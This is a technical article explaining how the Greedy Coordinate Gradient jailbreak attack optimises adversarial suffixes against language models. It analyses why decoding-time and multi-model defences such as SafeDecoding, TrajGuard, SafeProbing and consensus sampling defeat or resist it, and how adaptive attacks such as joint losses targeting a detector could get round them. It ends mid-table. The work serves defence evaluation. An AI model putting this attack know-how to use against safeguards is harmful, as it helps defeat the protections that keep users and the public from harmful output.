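# Gradient-based jailbreak attacks against multi-model and decoding-time defences

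## How a token-gradient attack works and what it assumes

A jailbreak is any input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, whereas gradient-based attacks search for them automatically. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced one such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the request unchanged, appends a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix, and improves the suffix one token at a time, using the model's gradients as a guide. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

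In its standard form, GCG attacks a single model whose weights the attacker holds, but many defences do not fit this setup. A multi-model defence produces its final output from two or more models, for instance by mixing their predictions or by having a guard model (a separate classifier) approve or block the main model's inputs and outputs. A decoding-time defence changes how a system scores, chooses, checks or withdraws output tokens during generation. Against either kind of defence, GCG may not run at all, or it may finish and return a suffix that has no effect. In both cases, a working suffix may still exist, so finding out where the attack went wrong requires examining its parts fairly closely.

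### Tokens, decoding and access

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Different model families use different tokenizers. Given a sequence of tokens $x_{1:n}$, the model computes one number, a logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

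Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random, often after dividing the logits by a "temperature". A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. The chosen token is added to the sequence and the model runs again. A chat product puts the user's message inside a template with a system prompt and role markers, and the user controls only the message.

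White-box access gives an attacker the model's weights, from which they can compute gradients. Grey-box access gives them output scores such as log-probabilities, and black-box access only the generated text. GCG needs white-box access to the model it optimises against.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it obtains a response that a judge rates as harmful, so the figure depends heavily on the judge. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, which sometimes required a human reader to decide. A simpler test, set out in full in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), counts every reply as a success, even nonsense, unless it contains a phrase from a fixed list of apologies and refusals. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence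 of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, applied a phrase list and a GPT-4o judge to GCG attacks on two small open models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the phrase list gave an ASR of 93.3% and the judge 62.6%; on Llama-3.2-1B they gave 68.7% and 39.9%. Success rates from the period when phrase lists were common therefore need to be adjusted downward, though nobody can say exactly how far for a model that was never re-judged.

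### The loss

GCG does not optimise for the harmful answer itself. The attacker normally doesn't have that answer, and any one wording of it would be an arbitrary pick among many. The target is instead a short affirmative opening that repeats the request. For the harmless request "write a limerick about my cat", it would be something like "Sure, here is a limerick about your cat". Write $q$ for the request, $a$ for the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

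$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\log p(t_{1:H} \mid q, a) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid q, a, t_{<h})$$

Each term in the loss conditions on the earlier tokens of the target, even where the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. It allows one forward pass (one run of the model from input to logits) to yield the whole sum. It also means that the attack computes its loss without any decoding, which matters a lot when a defence sits in the decoder.

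The attack optimises the probability of the affirmative opening as a proxy for the harmful answer the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way. They also considered shorter targets. Raising the probability of "Sure" alone is easier, but the search might then find a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke, to which "Sure" is also a good reply. Repeating the request in the target makes this less likely.

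The loss on the target phrase is still an imperfect measure of whether an attack succeeds. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes outputs that begin with the target phrase and then turn into a refusal, and others that appear to comply but contain nothing harmful, such as code with an alarming function name and a safe body. A model could also answer a request in full without ever using the target phrase, which would count as a failure under this loss. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) drops the fixed opening for this reason and proposes an objective that depends on the meaning of the model's output. Most work on GCG has kept the opening, mainly because the loss takes so little computation.

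### One step of the search

A suffix is made of discrete tokens, so the attacker can only swap tokens and can't lower the loss through small adjustments, as one does with a network's weights in training. With 20 suffix positions and a vocabulary of, for example, 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing each one would take a separate forward pass. GCG uses the gradient to reduce the number of swaps it has to test.

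The gradient needs a continuous input. GCG gets one by writing the token at each position as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. A model normally looks up a token's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents it) as a row in a table. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, multiplying the one-hot vector by that table returns the same row, and the multiplication has a derivative where the lookup has none. Differentiating the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors then gives one number for each position $i$ and each vocabulary token $v$. By the chain rule, that number is

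$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top} w_v$$

where $e_i$ is the current embedding at position $i$ and $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The straight-line, or first-order, estimate of what a swap does to the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) - \mathcal{L}(\text{current}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(w_v - e_i)$$

The term containing $e_i$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so sorting tokens by $g_{i,v}$ gives the same order as sorting them by estimated improvement.

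One backward pass (the computation that produces the gradient) computes the whole table of $g_{i,v}$. For each position, GCG keeps a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 256, which gives 5,120 possible swaps for 20 positions. GCG then draws 512 candidates, each of them the current suffix with one token changed, by picking a position uniformly at random and then a token uniformly at random from that position's shortlist. It runs all 512 through the model to compute their exact losses, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. The published algorithm does not compare this candidate with the suffix it replaces, so a step can increase the loss.

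Implementations check that a candidate's tokens stay the same when converted to text and tokenised again. The attacker optimises token IDs but eventually sends text, and an unusual sequence of tokens may be split differently when the model's tokeniser processes that text. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG discards candidates that fail this check, unless every candidate in the batch fails.

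A standard run has 500 steps with 512 evaluations each, for a total of 256,000 forward evaluations and 500 backward passes. The forward evaluations use far more compute than the backward passes. Tan and colleagues used a smaller run of 200 steps with a batch of 100, or 20,000 evaluations, and obtained a judged ASR of 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. They attribute the low figure to the model's size. A run of the same size reached 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the two models clearly differ, but it is not known how much a full run would raise the 4.0%.

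The attacker can also optimise one suffix for many requests. GCG then clips each request's gradient to unit length, sums the gradients and the losses over the requests, and adds a new request only when the suffix already works on the earlier ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues trained a suffix on 25 requests and reported an ASR of 88% on those and 84% on 100 others.

### A worked example

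Suppose a toy model answers the question "what colour is the sky?" with one of two words, "blue" or "grey", and the attacker wants "blue". The suffix is a single token. The vocabulary has five invented tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers $(a, b)$, and the logit of "blue" exceeds the logit of "grey" by

$$z = 2a - a^2 + b$$

The probability of "blue" is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The suffix starts as "mip", which has the embedding $(0,0)$. At this embedding $z = 0$, so both answers are equally likely and the loss is 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is $(-1, -0.5)$ there, and its dot product with each token's embedding gives the estimates in the third column.

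| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss | Probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mip (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| tal | (3, 0) | −3.0 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| vesk | (0, 2) | −1.0 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| dru | (0, −1) | +0.5 | not computed | not computed |
| orn | (−1, 0) | +1.0 | not computed | not computed |

With $k = 2$, the shortlist holds "tal" and "vesk", and the gradient ranks "tal" well ahead. Its estimated drop of 3 is impossible, because it would take the loss from 0.69 to below zero, and a negative log-probability cannot be negative. "Tal" is so far from "mip" that the linear approximation fails, and the forward pass shows that the $-a^2$ term far outweighs the gain. A token in the same direction but a third as far away, at $(1,0)$, would have reduced the loss to 0.31.

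An attack that used only the gradient would install "tal" and push "blue" down to 5%. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist "tal" and "vesk" and exclude "dru" and "orn". It then computes the exact loss for both candidates and installs "vesk", which has the lower loss.

Distance causes the same problem in real models. Xu and colleagues point out that the product $g_{i,v}$ mixes how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how long the jump is. They propose sorting by direction first, which helps in their experiments. It would not help the toy attacker, because "tal" also has the better direction (its cosine with the downhill direction is 0.89, against 0.45 for "vesk"). The attacker could discover the mistake only by running the model.

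*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) attributes GCG's need for a batch as large as 512 to the inaccuracy of the gradient estimates. Cardoso and colleagues measured this inaccuracy on a related task, using GCG to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The shortlisted swaps that improved the objective were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the few very large improvements came disproportionately from the top. The estimate is therefore noisy but still gives some information on that task. Whether the same proportions hold for jailbreaks is unknown.

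Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They replaced the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state, and kept GCG's exact evaluation of the candidates. On Qwen2.5-3B, with requests from the HarmBench test set, the version with predicted gradients reached an ASR of 50.9% and ordinary GCG 49.4%, a difference well within the error bars. Suffixes of random tokens reached 5.9%, but these had not gone through any selection, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the success comes from the gradient and how much from trying hundreds of candidates per step (the evidence on searches without gradients bears on this). Results also varied widely by model, with ordinary GCG reaching 17.2% on Llama-2-7B and 5.0% on the newer Qwen3-4B in the same experiments.

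### Ancestry and refinements

GCG builds on earlier methods. HotFlip (2017) used one-hot gradients to estimate the effect of swaps, and work on universal triggers (2019) found short strings that made a model fail on many inputs. AutoPrompt (2020) used gradients to shortlist swaps and then evaluated them exactly, but it considered only one position in each round. GCG changed only this step, drawing candidates from all positions at once, which raised the rate at which Vicuna-7B produced an exact target string from 25% to 88%.

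Refinements since then have mostly changed the parts around the loop, judging by the list in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), which includes other target phrases, better starting suffixes, generators that learn from successful suffixes, and other positions in the prompt. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) put the optimised tokens before the request, which raised the judged ASR on Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 60% but lowered it on Mistral-7B from 94% to 71%. Some of the reported gains may be due to settings. In the comparison in *Claudini* (2026), plain GCG ended with an average loss of 4.43 and I-GCG, a well-known refinement, with 3.43, but plain GCG with automatically tuned settings reached 3.26.

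### Five assumptions

Each operation in the loop requires something of the system under attack. These requirements, numbered below, are easy to miss when the target is a single open model, because such a model meets nearly all of them. If requirement 1, 2 or 3 fails, the attacker cannot carry out the standard step. If 4 or 5 fails, the program still runs to the end and may report a low loss for a suffix that does not work, which is more likely to mislead anyone evaluating a defence.

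1. One computable loss. GCG ranks candidates by a single number, so everything the attacker wants has to fit into that number. With a guard model in place the attacker wants two things, a compliant answer and a guard that stays quiet, and the standard loss covers only the first. The remedy is a joint loss, one number that combines several objectives. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, give an example with a detector that reads the model's internal activations, called JBShield. Its developers had reported an ASR of 0% for GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar rewrote the loss to include the detector's own score, left the search procedure alone, and got an average of 46.2% over five configurations. An attack redesigned in this way, with knowledge of the defence, is an adaptive attack.

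2. A gradient that reaches the input tokens. The attacker needs the weights, and every operation between the suffix and the loss has to have a useful derivative. A discrete choice anywhere along the path cuts the connection: a sampled token, a model that paraphrases the prompt before another model reads it, a bare yes-or-no verdict. The result is either no gradient or a gradient of zero. Exact evaluation of candidates may remain possible all the same, and the experiment with guessed gradients suggests that a rough substitute can be good enough to fill the shortlist.

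3. One shared tokenizer. The table $g_{i,v}$ has one column for each vocabulary token. When two models share a tokenizer, the attacker can add their tables entry by entry, as Zou and colleagues did with several versions of Vicuna. When they don't, the tables differ in width, the same column stands for different strings, and a suffix that is 20 tokens long for one model may be 23 for the other, so there is nothing sensible to add. This blocks the joint gradient only. The suffix is still text that any model can read, and a transfer attack, which applies a suffix found on one system unchanged to another, needs no common vocabulary.

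4. A loss that predicts what the deployed system outputs. Two separate links have to hold. The affirmative opening has to lead on to a harmful answer, and *TAO-Attack* documents that it sometimes doesn't. The probabilities in the loss also have to be the ones the system decodes from. Because of teacher forcing, the loss reflects the model's raw predictions for a fixed text. If the deployed system then reweights those predictions, mixes in another model's, or deletes a half-finished answer, a suffix with a loss near zero may never yield the opening at all, let alone what should follow it.

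5. A system that behaves the same at each query. Within a step GCG compares 512 losses, and it carries the winner over into the next step. If the defence alters the prompt at random, or picks a different model for each query, then the candidates meet slightly different systems and the winner may just have been lucky. Randomness at the final test raises a further difficulty, which is what to count as a success. When Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on Google's PaLM-2 with sampled decoding, they looked at eight completions per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. A suffix that works on one query in five would pass that test 83% of the time, if the draws are independent. Under a single-query rule it would score 20%, and readers who compare two papers without checking this may take a difference in counting for a difference in robustness.

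## Defences that change decoding

GCG scores a suffix by the probability that one model gives to a fixed opening. A decoding-time defence can leave that probability unchanged and still make the system write something else. The loss then no longer predicts what the deployed system outputs, so requirement 4 fails. Most of these defences also break at least one other requirement, and which one depends on the kind of step they add.

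A step is smooth if a small change in the model's probabilities or internal state makes a small change in the result, and smooth steps have useful derivatives. The result of a piecewise constant step, such as a comparison with a threshold, changes only when the input crosses the threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A random step can return different results for the same input. Real defences tend to use several of these steps in sequence.

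### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that a GCG suffix made "Sure" by far the most probable first token for Vicuna-7B, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, were still among the top candidates. SafeDecoding therefore tries to make such tokens more probable than "Sure" by comparing the model with a more cautious copy of itself, called the expert.

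Training the expert takes very little data. The researchers collected 36 harmful queries from 18 categories and had the base model answer each one twice. GPT-4 kept only the explicit refusals, leaving at most 72 pairs of query and refusal. Fine-tuning on these pairs with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, took less than a minute. The researchers used the base model's own refusals because fine-tuning on public data tends to shift the first few tokens of an answer, and the next step needs two models whose lists of likely openings overlap.

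At each protected position, both models read the same text and rank the vocabulary by next-token probability. SafeDecoding takes the top $k$ tokens from each ranking and keeps those that appear in both, using the smallest $k$ that yields at least $c$ shared tokens. These shared tokens form the sample space, and the system can output nothing else at that position. Each token $x$ in the sample space then gets a score:

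$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,p'(x)$$

Here $p$ is the base model's probability and $p'$ the expert's. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the score would be a weighted average of the two. Xu and colleagues set $c = 5$ and $\alpha = 3$. With this $\alpha$, the score is $3p' - 2p$, so a higher base-model probability lowers a token's score. The formula raises the scores of tokens that fine-tuning made more likely and lowers the scores of those it made less likely.

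The system normalises the scores and picks a token. It does this for only the first $m = 2$ tokens, after which the base model continues alone with greedy decoding. The reasoning is the same as for GCG's target phrase, that the opening of an answer largely determines the rest. Stopping after two tokens also limits the extra computation and makes the system less likely to refuse harmless requests.

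#### Why a suffix tuned on the base model misses

Suppose an online bookshop has told its assistant never to reveal endings, and a user asks who the murderer is in a detective novel. The user adds a suffix that makes the base model open with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.1. For the same prompt, the expert's probabilities are 0.45 and 0.3. "Sure" then scores $3 \times 0.45 - 2 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ and "Sorry" scores $3 \times 0.3 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, so the system refuses, although either model on its own would have opened with "Sure".

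The table below compares this suffix with two possible replacements. All the numbers are invented.

| Suffix | "Sure": $p$, $p'$ | "Sorry": $p$, $p'$ | Score of "Sure" | Score of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Better on the base model only | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Better on the expert only | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

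Standard GCG on the base model would accept the suffix in the middle row as an improvement, because it lowers the loss on "Sure" from 0.51 to 0.43. Against SafeDecoding this suffix is worse than the original, because each percentage point that the base model adds to the probability of "Sure" takes two points off the score if the expert's probability doesn't change. The suffix in the bottom row defeats the defence, but its loss on the base model is the same as the original's, so the search would not favour it.

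A suffix can also raise the probability of "Sure" in both models, which is quite likely because the expert is a lightly modified copy of the base model. The score of "Sure" then rises only if the expert's probability grows by more than two-thirds as much as the base model's. A suffix tuned on the base model may therefore help the attacker, but only by luck, because the search does not optimise that score.

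The formula can also produce negative scores. If the expert gave "Sure" only 0.3, the score would be $-0.3$. The method normalises the scores to sum to 1, but its description includes no rule for negative ones. Dividing by a positive total leaves them negative, so they can't be used as sampling probabilities. This hardly matters under greedy selection, which only needs the highest score. An implementation that samples has to add its own rule, such as setting negative scores to zero. That would create a flat region where small improvements to a suffix don't change the score.

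SafeDecoding breaks requirement 4 but leaves most of GCG's other requirements in place. The expert keeps the base model's vocabulary, so the two share a tokenizer (requirement 3), and with greedy selection the system behaves the same at each query (requirement 5). The score is smooth except for jumps when a token enters or leaves the sample space. An attacker with both sets of weights could therefore differentiate the score using a joint loss. *SafeDecoding* anticipates new attacks of some kind and suggests drawing $\alpha$ and $m$ at random, which would break requirement 5 as well.

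#### The 2024 results

On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding reduced GCG's ASR from 100% to 4%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following marked out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63, and the average time per token rose by 7%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ASR fell from 32% to 0% and the MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.07, while the average time per token rose by 3%.

At least one of the six attacks in the test was harder to stop than GCG. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text stopped every GCG suffix on Vicuna because the suffixes are gibberish. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve more natural-sounding prompts, had an ASR of 88% with or without the filter and 0% under SafeDecoding.

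Most of the protection seems to come from the expert. Used alone on Vicuna, it held GCG's attack success rate (ASR) to 8%, but it also refused many harmless prompts and scored 3.46 on MT-Bench. Combining it with the base model restored nearly all of the lost usefulness and lowered the ASR slightly more.

How strongly the 4% success rate supports a claim of robustness depends on how the suffixes were made. According to the appendix on attack setup, Xu and colleagues took 50 harmful queries and generated attack prompts for each model with the original GCG settings, except that for some models other than Vicuna they reused prompts made for Llama-2. The Vicuna suffixes were therefore tuned on Vicuna, and the appendix describes no attack on the combined score. So the 4% is the success rate of suffixes that maximise $p$ against a system that decodes from $3p' - 2p$. Given the arithmetic above,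 one would expect a low rate even if the combined system had many working suffixes of its own.

The counting may also overstate how well the defence works. SafeDecoding controls only the first two tokens, and the base model then generates the rest alone with the suffix still in its context. In 31 of 250 responses, the system first refused and then complied. The paper calls such cases rare, but they make up about 12% of the responses.

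The ASR is based on a phrase list, which can count an answer that refuses and then complies as a refusal. The paper's second measure, a harm rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4, can help reveal these cases. Under a role-play attack called DeepInception, the model Guanaco had an ASR of only 2% with SafeDecoding but an average harm rating of 2.54, compared with 0% and 1.08 for Vicuna. The paper's example of a refusal that turns into compliance also comes from Guanaco, so such answers probably explain part of the gap between its low ASR and its harm rating. DeepInception still succeeded every time on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model.

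SafeDecoding has performed less well in later tests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, ran seven jailbreak attacks, none of them GCG, on two newer models. With SafeDecoding, the share of attack prompts withstood rose from 31.0% to 32.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 19.3% for Mistral-7B, compared with no defence.

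Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, report substantial compliance under GCG on the same Mistral-7B and on Gemma-7B. They also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 500 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The model refused one question without a defence and 393 with SafeDecoding. This is hard to reconcile with the small loss on MT-Bench, though this study also used a phrase list to count refusals. Both groups were testing SafeDecoding as a competitor to their own defence and had little reason to tune it carefully. Even so, the 2024 figures look specific to the models and attacks of that year.

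### Rewinding and self-evaluation

Unlike SafeDecoding, which keeps every token it chooses, RAIN (2023) can rewind and discard text it has already generated. According to Xu and colleagues, the model evaluates its own output, and these evaluations guide generation.

The bookshop assistant can illustrate a simplified version. Suppose a suffix gives the opening "Sure, the murderer is" a probability of 0.95. The system generates this opening, then has the same model rate its acceptability from 0 to 1. The rating is 0.2, below the required 0.5, so the system deletes the opening and restarts the answer with a different continuation. The model then writes "Sorry, I can't give away the ending", which the system keeps because it is rated 0.9.

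GCG's loss for this suffix is $-\log 0.95 = 0.05$, close to the lowest possible value, but the user still receives a refusal. Raising the probability of the opening to 0.99 would not change that, and nor would raising the rating from 0.2 to 0.4. The system keeps the opening only once the rating reaches 0.5, even though a rating of 0.4 is two-thirds of the way there.

Requirement 4 fails here because the loss covers the first draft, which the system may delete. Requirement 2 fails because the decision to keep or rewind is piecewise constant, so no gradient passes through it. If the system samples its new continuations, requirement 5 also fails because the sampling is random. The tokenizer causes no trouble because the same model writes and rates the text.

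If the system reads the rating off the model's token probabilities, then for any fixed draft the rating is a smooth function of the suffix until it is compared with 0.5. An attacker with the weights could therefore put the rating itself into the loss. The rating may also be easier to influence than that of an independent guard, because the same model produces it, possibly with the suffix still in its context.

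### Safety checks inside speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large target model by having a small draft model write ahead. The target model then checks the draft, which takes less time than writing the text itself. In the standard version, the checking rule guarantees that the output has exactly the same distribution as the target model's own. This version would do little to stop GCG, because a loss computed on the target model would still reflect what the system outputs.

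*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a looser version in which the target model judges whole segments of text, such as one step of a chain of reasoning. The main experiments use Qwen3-32B as the target and Qwen3-1.7B as the draft model. The target produces two scores for each segment in a single pass. The quality score is the digit from 0 to 9 to which the target gives the highest probability after processing a scoring prompt. The safety score comes from the safety head, a small added network that takes as input the target's hidden state (a vector of numbers inside the model) at the segment's last token. To train the head, the researchers cut responses into steps and had a guard model, Qwen3Guard, label each partial response as safe or unsafe.

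The system checks safety first. It accepts a segment if the safety score reaches its threshold and the quality is high enough. If the segment is safe but low-quality, the target model rewrites it. If the safety score is too low, the system rolls back, inserts a sentence telling the model to check for harm and refuse if it finds any, and has the draft model write several new candidates. It keeps the candidate with the highest safety score.

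Suppose the bookshop uses this system with a threshold of 0.5. The draft model begins to name the murderer and the segment scores 0.3, so the system rolls back and generates five new candidates. They score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, and the system keeps the one with 0.7, a polite refusal. On another day, the same prompt produces scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so no candidate passes. If the system reaches its retry limit without a passing candidate, it outputs the best-scoring one even though it is below the threshold.

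The *SafeSpec* paper gives a formula for the chance that at least one of $K$ candidates passes:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(K) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{safe}})^K$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance that a single candidate passes. If it is 0.2, at least one of five draws passes with probability 0.67. The rollback and the inserted sentence are meant to raise $p_{\text{safe}}$, and at 0.5 the probability is 0.97. An attacker's suffix that pushed $p_{\text{safe}}$ down to 0.05 would cut the probability to 0.23. "Safe" means only that the head gave a high score, so a harmful segment that the head wrongly scores as safe also counts as a success.

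The redraws are random, so requirement 5 fails. The thresholds and the choice of the best candidate are piecewise constant, so requirement 2 fails too. Requirement 4 fails because the draft model writes most of the text. The target model, Qwen3-32B, writes a segment only when the draft is safe but poor, so lowering its loss mostly improves predictions that the system never decodes from. However, the two models share a tokenizer, and the safety score itself is smooth because the head is a small differentiable network on top of the hidden state.

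Xu and colleagues report that SafeSpec reduces attack success on Qwen3-32B by 15% while running 2.06 times as fast on harmless work. When prompt-based defences were added to the same fast pipeline, the average attack success rate stayed above 30%. These results mainly show that a defence can provide some protection while increasing speed, not that it can resist an attacker who optimises against the safety head.

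### Monitoring during generation

Other defences monitor the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway, without changing how tokens are chosen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that the hidden states for jailbreak prompts lie in a middle region, mixed with those for harmless prompts. As the model begins to write concrete instructions, the hidden states drift towards a region typical of harmful requests.

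TrajGuard measures this drift in eight of the model's layers. For each layer, the researchers located a benign and a malicious region using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. At every new token, the system computes the hidden state's distance to the benign region minus its distance to the malicious one. A high value means the state has moved towards the malicious region. The system averages this difference over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers. It mixes the result into a running score. If that score is at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system raises an alarm and pauses generation.

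The table shows invented contrasts, after averaging, for five tokens of an answer. The running score starts at zero, and at each token it becomes half the new contrast plus half the previous score. The threshold is 2.5.

| Token | Contrast | Running score | Tokens in a row at or above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.63 | 3 (alarm) |

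After the alarm, the target model itself reads the prompt and the partial answer and returns a verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE. If the verdict is UNSAFE, the system ends the answer. If it is SAFE, the system resets the running score and resumes generation.

Suppose that a suffix lowers the contrast at token 5 from 4 to 3. The running score falls to 3.13 and the alarm still goes off, so an outside observer sees no change. If the contrast falls to 1, the running score is 2.13 and the alarm does not go off. The running score changes smoothly with the hidden states, apart from small kinks where the averaging drops extreme values. The alarm and the verdict are piecewise constant, so no gradient passes through them and they do not meet requirement 2.

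Requirement 1 also fails, because the attacker now needs both a compliant answer and either a low running score or a verdict of SAFE. On Llama-2-7B, the score of jailbroken answers deteriorated only after more than 37 tokens on average, while on Vicuna-7B it deteriorated almost immediately. A typical GCG target phrase ends well before token 37, so for a model like Llama-2 the loss does not cover the part of the answer that triggers the defence, and requirement 4 fails too.

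Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% across four open models and 12 attacks, including GCG. The monitoring takes 5.2 milliseconds per token and wrongly stops fewer than 1.5% of harmless answers. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the top harm score of 5, so a partly harmful answer could count as a successful defence. The verdict may also be a weak point, because the model that gives it has the attacker's suffix in its context, and that suffix has already worked on the same model once.

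Zhao and colleagues propose SafeProbing, which detects harmful answers using word probabilities instead of distances. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. SafeProbing therefore appends "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer, hidden from the user, and measures how likely a copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The copy is fine-tuned to separate harmful from harmless answers, while the original model writes the answer. If the average loss on those words is below 2.0 (a typical probability above about 14% per token), the system stops and returns a fixed refusal.

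SafeProbing runs this check at a random 20% of decoding steps. The probe works best as the harmful content appears, and its signal weakens afterwards. If each step has an independent 20% chance of being checked and only ten tokens of an answer would trigger the probe, the answer goes undetected with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. With five such tokens, the probability is 33%.

For a fixed answer, the probe's loss is a smooth function of the suffix, but the threshold makes the decision piecewise constant, and the checks happen at random times. Requirements 1, 2 and 4 fail for much the same reasons as with TrajGuard, and requirement 5 also fails because of the random timing. An attacker who has only the original model's weights cannot compute the probe's exact loss, because that requires the fine-tuned copy.

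SafeProbing stopped 95.1% of the attack prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% on Mistral-7B, in the same experiments in which SafeDecoding did poorly. A much simpler defence, in which the model judges its own answer, stopped 80.1% and 93.6%, so the gain from probing during generation was fairly small on Mistral. The experiments did not include GCG, so they provide no direct evidence about optimised suffixes. Random checks also protect less against an attacker who can repeat a query, if the timing of the checks changes with each attempt.

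## Defences that combine several models

SafeDecoding and SafeProbing each use a second model, but it is a fine-tuned copy of the first and probably shares many of its weaknesses. Other defences combine models from different sources, in the hope that an input that jailbreaks one will not affect the others. The models can be combined in four main ways, each of which gives the attacker a different task.

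| Arrangement | How the system answers | What the attacker's input has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Combined output distributions | A rule merges the models' probabilities for each response | Make a harmful response likely under the merged probabilities |
| Guard model | A classifier checks the input, the output or both | Get a harmful response from the main model and a verdict of "allowed" from the guard |
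| Random choice | The system draws one of several models | Work on the model that the system happens to draw |
| Multi-agent review | Several agents (models with assigned roles) classify the request, write the response and check it | Get past every agent that can block or change the response |

A standard GCG attack optimises against one model and does not account for the others in the defence (requirement 4). A guard adds a second objective to the attack (requirement 1), and models from different families usually have different tokenizers (requirement 3).

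### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a flaw planted in a long program. Its method compares how probable a response is under several models and returns it only if enough of them could plausibly have generated it.

The method needs $k$ models. Each must be able to generate a complete response to the prompt and to compute the probability of any given response, which a language model does by multiplying its token probabilities. Grey-box access to each model is therefore enough. The operator also chooses $s$, the number of models that the guarantee relies on to be safe, and $R$, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

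1. The system picks one of the $k$ models at random, and that model generates a complete response $y$.
2. All $k$ models compute their probability for $y$, and the system sorts these from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. The system returns $y$ with the probability below. Otherwise it discards $y$ and starts a new round.

$$\text{accept}(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

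The numerator is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities and the denominator is the average of all of them. The ratio is close to 1 if the models roughly agree on $y$, and close to 0 if a single model accounts for most of the total. The system abstains after $R$ rounds without an accepted response.

#### An example with three models

Suppose the bookshop now runs three models, with $s = 2$ and $R = 3$. A user asks who the murderer is and adds a suffix that jailbreaks only model 3. The models can give only three replies, which keeps the arithmetic short. The probabilities are invented.

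| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.417 | 0.275 | 0.66 |
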